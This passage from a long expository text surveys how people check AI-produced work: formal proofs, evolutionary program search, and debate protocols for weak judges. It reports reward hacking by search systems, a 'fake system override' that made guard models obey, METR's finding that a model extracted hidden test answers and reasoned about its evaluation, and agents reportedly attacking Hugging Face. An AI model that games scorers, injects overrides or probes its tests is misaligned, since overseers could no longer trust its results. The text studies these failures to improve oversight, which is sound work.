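Operators also need to check whether the formal theorem is the one in the paper. In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The three papers that OpenAI retracted over a sign error had no Lean code.

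### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's result of 8 September concerns the forced version, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Such a breakdown counts as a solution to the official prize problem if the force fades quickly enough at large distances and late times. But many people care more about a fluid with no outside force, and Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reported that mathematicians were debating whether OpenAI had answered the original question.

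On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) noted that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the two hadn't yet released. Their claim is stronger than OpenAI's, but outsiders had less material to check it with at the time.

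OpenAI published Lean code and a written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed on 6 October that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

If the proof in the paper differs from the one written in Lean, the theorem is still secure, but the Lean check covers only the Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to understand the result will read the paper, and the argument there could contain an error that the check could not have caught.

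### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between subatomic particles. Solving the prize problem requires constructing the theory with full mathematical rigour and showing that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the theory's existence. A committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, held back the 1,147-page proof while they examined it.

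Douglas, Gross and colleagues concentrated on the definitions. On 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they explained that they were checking whether the formal statement used the standard meanings in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean. They withheld the written proof, which they said they did not "claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

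The committee released the written proof and the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November and marked each item as unassessed. In an accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

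A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the result doesn't solve even the first part of the prize problem. The official description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. Weak existence means that approximations to the theory have some limit. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … shows why this may not be enough. Its terms stay between −1 and 1, so a general theorem guarantees that some selection of them settles on a value, but the odd-numbered terms settle on 1 and the even-numbered ones on −1. In Yang–Mills theory, the terms are versions of the theory on ever finer grids, and knowing that a limit exists reveals little about its properties.

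The post objects to the name OpenAI gave the theorem, which the kernel can't check. It doesn't identify a wrong step in the proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone", but he expects the mass gap to take much longer. Being a milestone doesn't mean the result meets the conditions for half of the prize.

The committee argued that a short delay lets reviewers publish a proof with an account of what it doesn't establish. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, replied that the delay had left OpenAI's misleading claims unchallenged for a month. Finding the weak theorem shows that expert review was worth doing, but not that it had to be private. Outsiders with the same files could have looked for the same problem, and OpenAI had already announced the result.

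### Certainty without understanding

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's remark about Alpöge's result that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. Such a proof gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code, so readers have to trust the checking programs and the people who ran them.

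Human checking has never provided complete certainty either. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only 99 per cent sure it was right. Hales then spent more than a decade on a formal version, completing it in 2014. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a rival Riemann proof by Alessandro Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. People can read that draft, but it has gaps and nobody has confirmed it.

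Trusting a checker also differs from trusting an expert, since anyone with a large enough computer can run the checker again.

Knowing that the generalised hypothesis is true is useful in itself, because number theorists have proved many results that assume it. For example, if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a test that Gary Miller published in 1976 settles whether a number is prime. Eric Bach later proved a limit under which testing a 300-digit number takes at most about 950,000 trial values. Programmers can now rely on this method without reading Alpöge's proof.

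Learning only whether a conjecture is true is worth more when the answer is unexpected. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and wanted a proof largely for the new ideas it would require, so confirmation without those ideas gives them little of what they hoped for. OpenAI's October announcement also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on the speed of algorithms that experts had long assumed was correct. If the disproof is correct, computer scientists have to abandon that assumption even before they understand why it is false.

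The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Alpöge expected others to simplify his argument massively, and one team has compressed it to some 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is less than half of one per cent of the original. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft explanation of the methods. Terence Tao of UCLA calls such work "proof digestion" and wants mathematicians to give it more credit. But by December no journal had published a complete readable account, and a proof by a more capable machine may not have a short version.

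It is safer to use a theorem without understanding its proof than to use a machine or a drug without understanding its design, which could hide a harmful feature. People who use a theorem need to read only its statement, which may fit on one line. Studying the proof for its ideas is less safe, because a correct proof can carry a hidden message.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes, has a stricter standard than the kernel. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do.

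### Questions that can't be put formally

Lean could check the Riemann proof because the whole question can be stated in exact definitions. Only part of the question of whether a town's flood wall will last a century can be checked this way. Engineers could write equations for the river, the wall and the soil. A machine might prove from these that the wall holds against any flow up to 4,000 cubic metres a second, and Lean's kernel could confirm the proof. But the kernel can't confirm that the soil is as strong as the equations assume or that no larger flood will come. The engineers need measurements for the first and a forecast for the second, however good the machine is at mathematics.

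Nobody has exact definitions of words like "safe" or "fair". The operators could let the machine write them, but they would then have to judge whether the definitions matched what they had in mind. The Yang–Mills committee found this hard even for a theory that physicists have used for decades.

Computer programs are a more promising subject, because their behaviour already follows exact rules. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI systems that write proofs could make this much cheaper, although people would still have to specify what the program should do.

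Even for formal questions, the method can verify only successes. Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August was no evidence that the hypothesis was false or unprovable. An oracle can also falsely report that it failed, as Christiano's genies could.

A valid proof also doesn't show how the machine found it. If the machine in the old thought experiment had turned the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, its proof would have passed all of these checks.

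## Programs and circuits found by automatic search

Few engineering problems suit a proof assistant, so engineers usually build a design and test it. Computers can automate this by generating many designs, scoring each one in a test and keeping the best. Nobody has to know in advance how a good design would work, so the search can find solutions that people would not have thought of. But the search selects designs only by their scores, and a design can score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

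### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an early case from the University of Sussex, in which Thompson had a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Its output had to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

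The chip consisted of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner, and a string of 1,800 bits held their settings. He allowed no parts outside the chip and no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting the circuit time the signal. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

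The search began with 50 random strings. For each one, the computer set up the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering strings, favouring those with high scores. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between the two voltages. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations. At five seconds per test, this took just over two weeks, during which he worked on another project.

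Thompson had to correct the scoring formula to get this far. Small electrical effects had earned some credit for useless circuits that just connected the input to the output, and the search could not get past them. He changed the formula so that those circuits scored zero.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding cells at a constant value and watching whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells made a difference, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these at a constant value still made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Human designers avoid these effects because they make a circuit too hard to analyse, but nothing in the search ruled them out.

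The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the same settings into a different part of the chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent. He suspected that the circuit might fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips have exactly the same electrical properties, but the 1997 paper does not report a test of this.

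A circuit that worked only on this chip at room temperature got the same score as one that would have worked anywhere. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at various temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped the search would then find more general designs, but could not be certain because nobody can test every combination of conditions.

### How AlphaEvolve works

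In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which searches among computer programs instead of chip settings and uses a language model to write them. Two of the company's researchers tried it on 67 mathematical problems with Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a loop of four steps:

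1. The language model receives some of the better programs found so far, together with the user's advice, and writes altered versions.
2. The computer runs each new program within a fixed time limit.
3. A scoring program, which the user normally supplies, gives each result a number.
4. The system keeps the programs with the higher scores and returns to the first step.

Language models write a lot of bad code, but it does little harm here because low-scoring code is discarded. For hard problems, the evolved programs search for an answer instead of containing one. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best answer so far, so a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates.

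In one problem, the goal is to mark as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three of them forming an isosceles triangle. Three points in a line also count as a triangle if one is halfway between the others. The previous record was 110 points. Earlier researchers had guessed that 112 was possible but had not found such an arrangement in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the mathematicians had told it that the points probably lay mostly near the edge and in a nearly symmetrical pattern.

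A computer can confirm the result by comparing the distances within all 227,920 groups of three points. The squared distances are whole numbers, so the check has no rounding errors. The list of points is a certificate that 112 is possible, so the mathematicians can ignore the program that found it. The list doesn't show that 113 is impossible.

A better-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers, which computers do constantly. The school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and according to R&D World, nobody had beaten that for general tables. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which *AlphaEvolve* (2025) calls the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting for 56 years. Anyone can check the procedure by expanding the algebra.

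### Loopholes in the scoring program

On most of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known answer. Georgiev and colleagues also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the scoring program instead of solving the problem.

In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to test whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at equal distances from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance. Computers usually round such distances, so the scoring program needs a threshold for counting them as equal. If four corners lie within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from a far corner agree to about nine decimal places, and a poorly designed scoring program counts them as equal. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by dividing the error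 in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding the corners together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found no counterexample.

A puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad led to a milder failure. The task is to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. For a 2025 × 2025 grid, the answer is 2,112 tiles. The mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked on grids of every size, but they scored the program only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36 or 2025. The resulting program found the best tiling for the scored sizes but performed inconsistently on the rest.

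The evolved programs also exploited another AI system in a guessing game. They had to identify a hidden formula by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the formula and told not to reveal it. The programs came to use wordings that made the model mention the formula in its reply, and the best ones differed mainly in how quickly they managed this. The mathematicians then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no". This stopped the leaks, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, so the resulting program was less reliable than they had hoped. Low-bandwidth oracles are restricted in the same way, but to protect the people who read their answers.

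Georgiev and colleagues spent at most a few hours on average setting up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide the system towards valid solutions. People can often write a first scoring program in an afternoon, but they may learn what it omits only by seeing which answers it accepts.

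### Sakana's speed-ups

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which also combined language models with an evolutionary search. It wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out an AI model's calculations on graphics chips. Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard software library.

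Users of X who tried the kernels soon disputed the claimed speedups. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. The search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let a kernel avoid the check for correct results, so a kernel could score well for speed without computing the right answer. Sakana apologised. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had also exploited other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks.

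Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later listed the tricks that the benchmark's makers had seen. Some kernels did nothing but still passed, because the evaluation code read the output from memory that already held the correct answer.

Sakana's researchers then measured how much such loopholes had inflated the speed-ups. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of the search on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with loopholes. Some fake kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast as the originals, and a few of these can distort an average. If 49 kernels run 1.5 times as fast and one appears to run 80 times as fast, the average is about 3.1.

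A real speed-up of 1.49 times is still useful, since it cuts the running time by about a third. But each original task used only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass and then fail on data of a different shape. The replacement benchmark from Lange and colleagues varies the inputs.

Physical limits provide a check on reported speeds that doesn't depend on the evaluation code. If a chip can read 3,000 gigabytes a second, a task that needs one gigabyte of fresh data takes at least a third of a millisecond. A kernel reported to finish that task in a hundredth of a millisecond can't have done all the work.

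### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the operators want a program that sorts numbers, and they test it on the list 3, 1, 2. The test accepts any output in which no number is larger than the next one. A program that returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, to fix a bug in a sorting program. Their tests measured only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

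If the operators required the output to be as long as the input, 0, 0, 0 would pass. They could instead require it to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Only 1, 2, 3 meets that requirement and is in order, so this fully specifies what they want for this list.

The test can still apply the requirement incorrectly. A program might delete the numbers from the original list and then return an empty one, so the two lists would match if the test compared them afterwards. To prevent this, the operators have to keep a copy of the input that the program can't change. The kernels that did nothing passed for a related reason, because they shared memory with the code that tested them.

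With a protected copy, a pass means that the program sorted the test lists. It could still have stored the answers to those lists and could fail on every other one, so the operators should use new lists each time. They also haven't tested how long the program takes to sort a million numbers, or whether it sends the list to somebody else, which may matter more than the sorting if the numbers are salaries.

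### Welcome surprises

Thompson's unconnected cells and the empty list from GenProg's sorting program both surprised the people who found them, but only Thompson's circuit did its job. To tell a welcome surprise from specification gaming, operators can ask whether they would still accept the result for its purpose if they knew how it worked. Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with the physical properties of silicon, so he was pleased that the circuit used them, but a manufacturer that needed a million identical devices would have rejected it.

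A logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. Three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind a certain door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time, but cheap language models played the guards and misunderstood the convoluted questions, so it won only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. After further attempts, AlphaEvolve won $110 every time by announcing a fake system override that ordered the guards to tell the truth.

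This solution to the puzzle is cheating, since the guards no longer follow the rules. It is still a useful warning about language models. The score was the average winnings, which rose in the same way whether AlphaEvolve asked clearer questions or broke the rules.

When operators don't understand a solution well enough to judge it, they can measure its benefit in a setting that wasn't used in the search, as the user who found Sakana's slowdown did. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this idea to thousands of runs by AI agents that improve code. The agents could raise a score that was easy to compute, while the researchers kept a separate set of realistic tasks to check whether the code had really improved. If a gain disappears on the separate tasks, the operators know that something is wrong, even if they can't tell how the agents raised the score.

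### Scores that depend on what counts as cheating

Separate tests help only if the system can't access them. The US standards agency NIST found that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, looked up published solutions to hacking exercises during tests. In June 2026, METR reported that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted trial solutions in some tasks with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests, and that in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

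METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this isn't how long a model can keep running. It is the time that people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it treated the attempts in which it detected cheating:

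| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

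METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may reflect how people set the tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

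The consequences can also extend beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were being scored in their test.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misbehaviour. If later models cheated much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Test scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a model that is caught cheating less often has become more honest or better at hiding what it does.

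### Flaws that somebody planted

Testing a large random sample of inputs will probably reveal an accidental fault, because such faults usually affect many inputs. Someone who plants a flaw can make it affect far fewer. Suppose the program sorts lists of ten numbers, each of which can take 2³² values. There are 2³²⁰ such lists, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. If the program misbehaves on only one of them, the person who planted the flaw need only supply that list once to trigger it, but a computer that tried a billion random lists a second for a century would have a chance of less than one in 10⁷⁷ of finding it.

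Random testing also assumes that the program behaves in tests as it does in use. Nobody can assume this of a system that recognises tests, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Bostrom's deceptive oracle, which lies only where nobody can check, would pass every check. Thompson's search had no aim of its own, so it could not have set a deliberate trap in its circuit, though the circuit could be fragile. When a capable language model writes the designs, the operators need some other reason to believe there is no trap.

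Reading the design may help if it is short and people understand every part. Thompson had just 32 cells to examine, yet he could only suggest how the unconnected ones affected the rest. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but only for the properties included in its statement.

The operators don't have to trust the sorting program. They can run it on an isolated computer and check every list it returns against a protected copy of the input. If the planted flaw produces a wrong list, the check will reject it before anyone uses it. The same approach works for the 112 points on the grid, where people use the answer and discard the program. It doesn't work for a flood wall, which nobody can fully check before the town depends on it.

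## Judging an answer through debate between machines

If an AI system produces a long argument that a town's flood wall will last a century, the town council probably can't follow all of it. But the council could ask an equally capable system to attack the argument, then decide which system was right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way.

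In the proposed game, two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Whatever one system wins, the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training should produce systems that answer honestly from the start. Operators could then use the opening answers without holding a debate each time.

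Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a move by a champion program is good. But a second copy of the program can play the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the beginner counts the score. A full explanation of why the move is good would cover an enormous tree of possible games, but the beginner sees only one path through it.

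A debate in words also follows a single line of argument. If one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, the first may object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second may reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the dispute that the systems expect to decide the matter, not a full comparison of the two places.

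### From 1,024 steps to one

Suppose the argument for the flood wall relies on a simulation with 1,024 steps, each of which calculates the wall's state from the previous one. The defender claims the wall is still standing at the end, and the challenger says the final state is wrong. They agree on the starting state. The judge has time to check one step.

The defender states what the wall looked like after step 512. If the challenger accepts this, the error must come later, and if it doesn't, the error must come earlier. Either way, 512 steps remain in dispute. The defender then gives the state halfway through those, and the number of disputed steps keeps halving:

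1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten halvings, the two systems agree on the state before a single step and disagree on the state after it. The judge works out that step and rules against whichever system got it wrong. A simulation with about a million steps would need only twenty halvings. If the defender's simulation is correct, any series of choices the challenger makes leads to a correct step.

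This works only if each step has one right result, so it fails for simulations that include random events. The judge also needs access to the facts. For example, two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge can't see it.

### What a weak judge can decide in theory

To find out which questions a judge could settle with the help of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a program can answer alone form a class called P. If a system supplies a certificate for the program to check, such as the factor 83 of 8051, the program can settle the questions in a larger class called NP.

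An opponent extends the range further. If the defender says x and the challenger replies y, the defender can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts x

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

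Counting the primes up to a very large number is one such problem, and a small case shows how the debate would go. Suppose the defender claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. There are 15 up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, so when the defender splits its total between the two halves, it has to overstate at least one of them. The challenger picks that half and the defender splits it again, and this repeats until the defender must claim that a single number is prime when it isn't. If that number is 91, the judge only has to check that 7 × 13 = 91.

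The result assumes optimal play, meaning that both systems always find the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge applies its rule without error and that wording cannot sway it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In their much simpler experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

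### Flaws that nobody can find

The challenger can halve the dispute only if it can tell which half contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests of the game with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two different 300-digit primes. Both systems can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. The defender divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,024 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these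 claims is false, but neither system can tell which. If the challenger guesses at every halving, it reaches the false claim with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

so the defender nearly always wins with a false answer. Here the judge could just run the fast test, but most questions have no such shortcut. The judge also can't simply believe a challenger who says that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument.

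A challenger with unlimited computing power could find the factor, so this doesn't contradict the PSPACE result. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters in this protocol have to write out the whole argument, not only the disputed part, in steps that a person could judge.

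Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require the challenger to find the flaw. The defender splits its claim into parts, and the challenger gives each part a probability of being true. The defender then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. Suppose there are ten parts and exactly one is false, but neither system can tell which. The challenger gives each part 90 per cent. If the defender calls one of these figures too low and the judge rules on that part, the defender gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is

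0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The defender also earns an opening reward that depends on the probability the challenger gives to the whole claim. The challenger detects that one part is false, so it sets this probability at zero, and the defender gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

An honest defender can still win, but only if small doubts about parts of the argument don't overturn its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Suppose the claim is that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong, so the claim is fairly stable. If only 46 studies supported the drug, one bad study would overturn the claim, and the protocol could reject it even if it were true. A long mathematical proof is unstable because every step has to hold. The method is therefore better suited to questions in medicine or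 engineering that depend on many pieces of evidence.

The challenger should need only slightly more computing power than the defender, but the proven bound includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. The guarantee against a dishonest defender also holds only on average over many questions. In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

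*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, with a guarantee for each question. The challenger can win by showing that the argument is too unstable. Otherwise, it picks one part at random to dispute. If the defender claims that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug but at most half really do, then at least 15 of the 60 don't, and a random pick has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one of them.

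Suppose the defender backs up each study with a similar argument, and the debate goes three levels deep. Each debate then has at least a (1/4)³, or 1/64, chance of ending at a false statement. The chance that none of 300 such debates ends at one is at most (63/64)³⁰⁰, just under 1 per cent. Checking everything would mean looking at 90³, or 729,000, statements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how the judge makes decisions.

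*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge has to inspect and concludes that a few human judgements may be enough even for complex tasks. All these results assume the judge rules correctly on the final, simple claims.

### A weak player with strong advisers

Chess offers an easy way to study how a weak judge copes with much stronger advisers. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player a randomly chosen adviser, which may be set up to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting a friendly adviser, but not which kind they have.

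The player chooses a move before hearing the advice, and may then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggests. This lets researchers measure the effect of the advice. They could vary the adviser's chance of being friendly to find the threshold below which the player does best to ignore the adviser. A threshold of 40 per cent would be a stronger argument against using oracles than one of 20 per cent.

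It can make sense to follow an adviser who is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. A player who guesses wins 10 per cent of the time, but a player who follows an adviser with a 20 per cent chance of being friendly wins at least 20 per cent of the time. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position faces a similar choice. Miller and colleagues wanted to avoid such cases because they reveal little about whether the player can judge advice.

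A hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good but fail later, because the player will stop listening if it suggests obvious blunders. The best move may look strange to a weak player, so a friendly adviser may have to recommend a worse move that the player will accept.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a trial with human advisers. A weak player called Alex played a chess program somewhat stronger than himself, with advice from three better players. One adviser was honest and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. Alex won after about two and a half hours, but he was 70 per cent sure that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves, and found it much easier to compare the suggestions than to think of good moves himself.

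At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move. To gain Alex's trust, one of the deceivers made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the worry was justified, so the deceiver had accidentally saved Alex from a serious error. At move 30, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but this looked suspicious, so Alex played something else.

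The result is mildly encouraging, but Zane organised only two games, the program played badly, and one deceiver said the game had ended before they could do real damage. The gap in skill was also far smaller than the one between people and a superintelligence. *AI debate*, posted later that month, let club players test themselves on two positions, one of which came with a written debate between two imaginary AIs.

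### Judges who can and can't see the evidence

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the advisers in such experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore have been right only half the time.

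The advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the passage, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding the relevant evidence. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others got more mixed results on mathematics, programming and logic problems in which nothing was hidden from the judge. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four methods worked less well as the stronger system improved.

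Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic based on the strong model could agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, which here gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

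| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. In the other three, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. A single criticism helped about as much as a full debate with rebuttals. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but operators could test for both weaknesses before relying on a debate.

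### Human judges and machine judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five set-ups. The questions covered little-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each.

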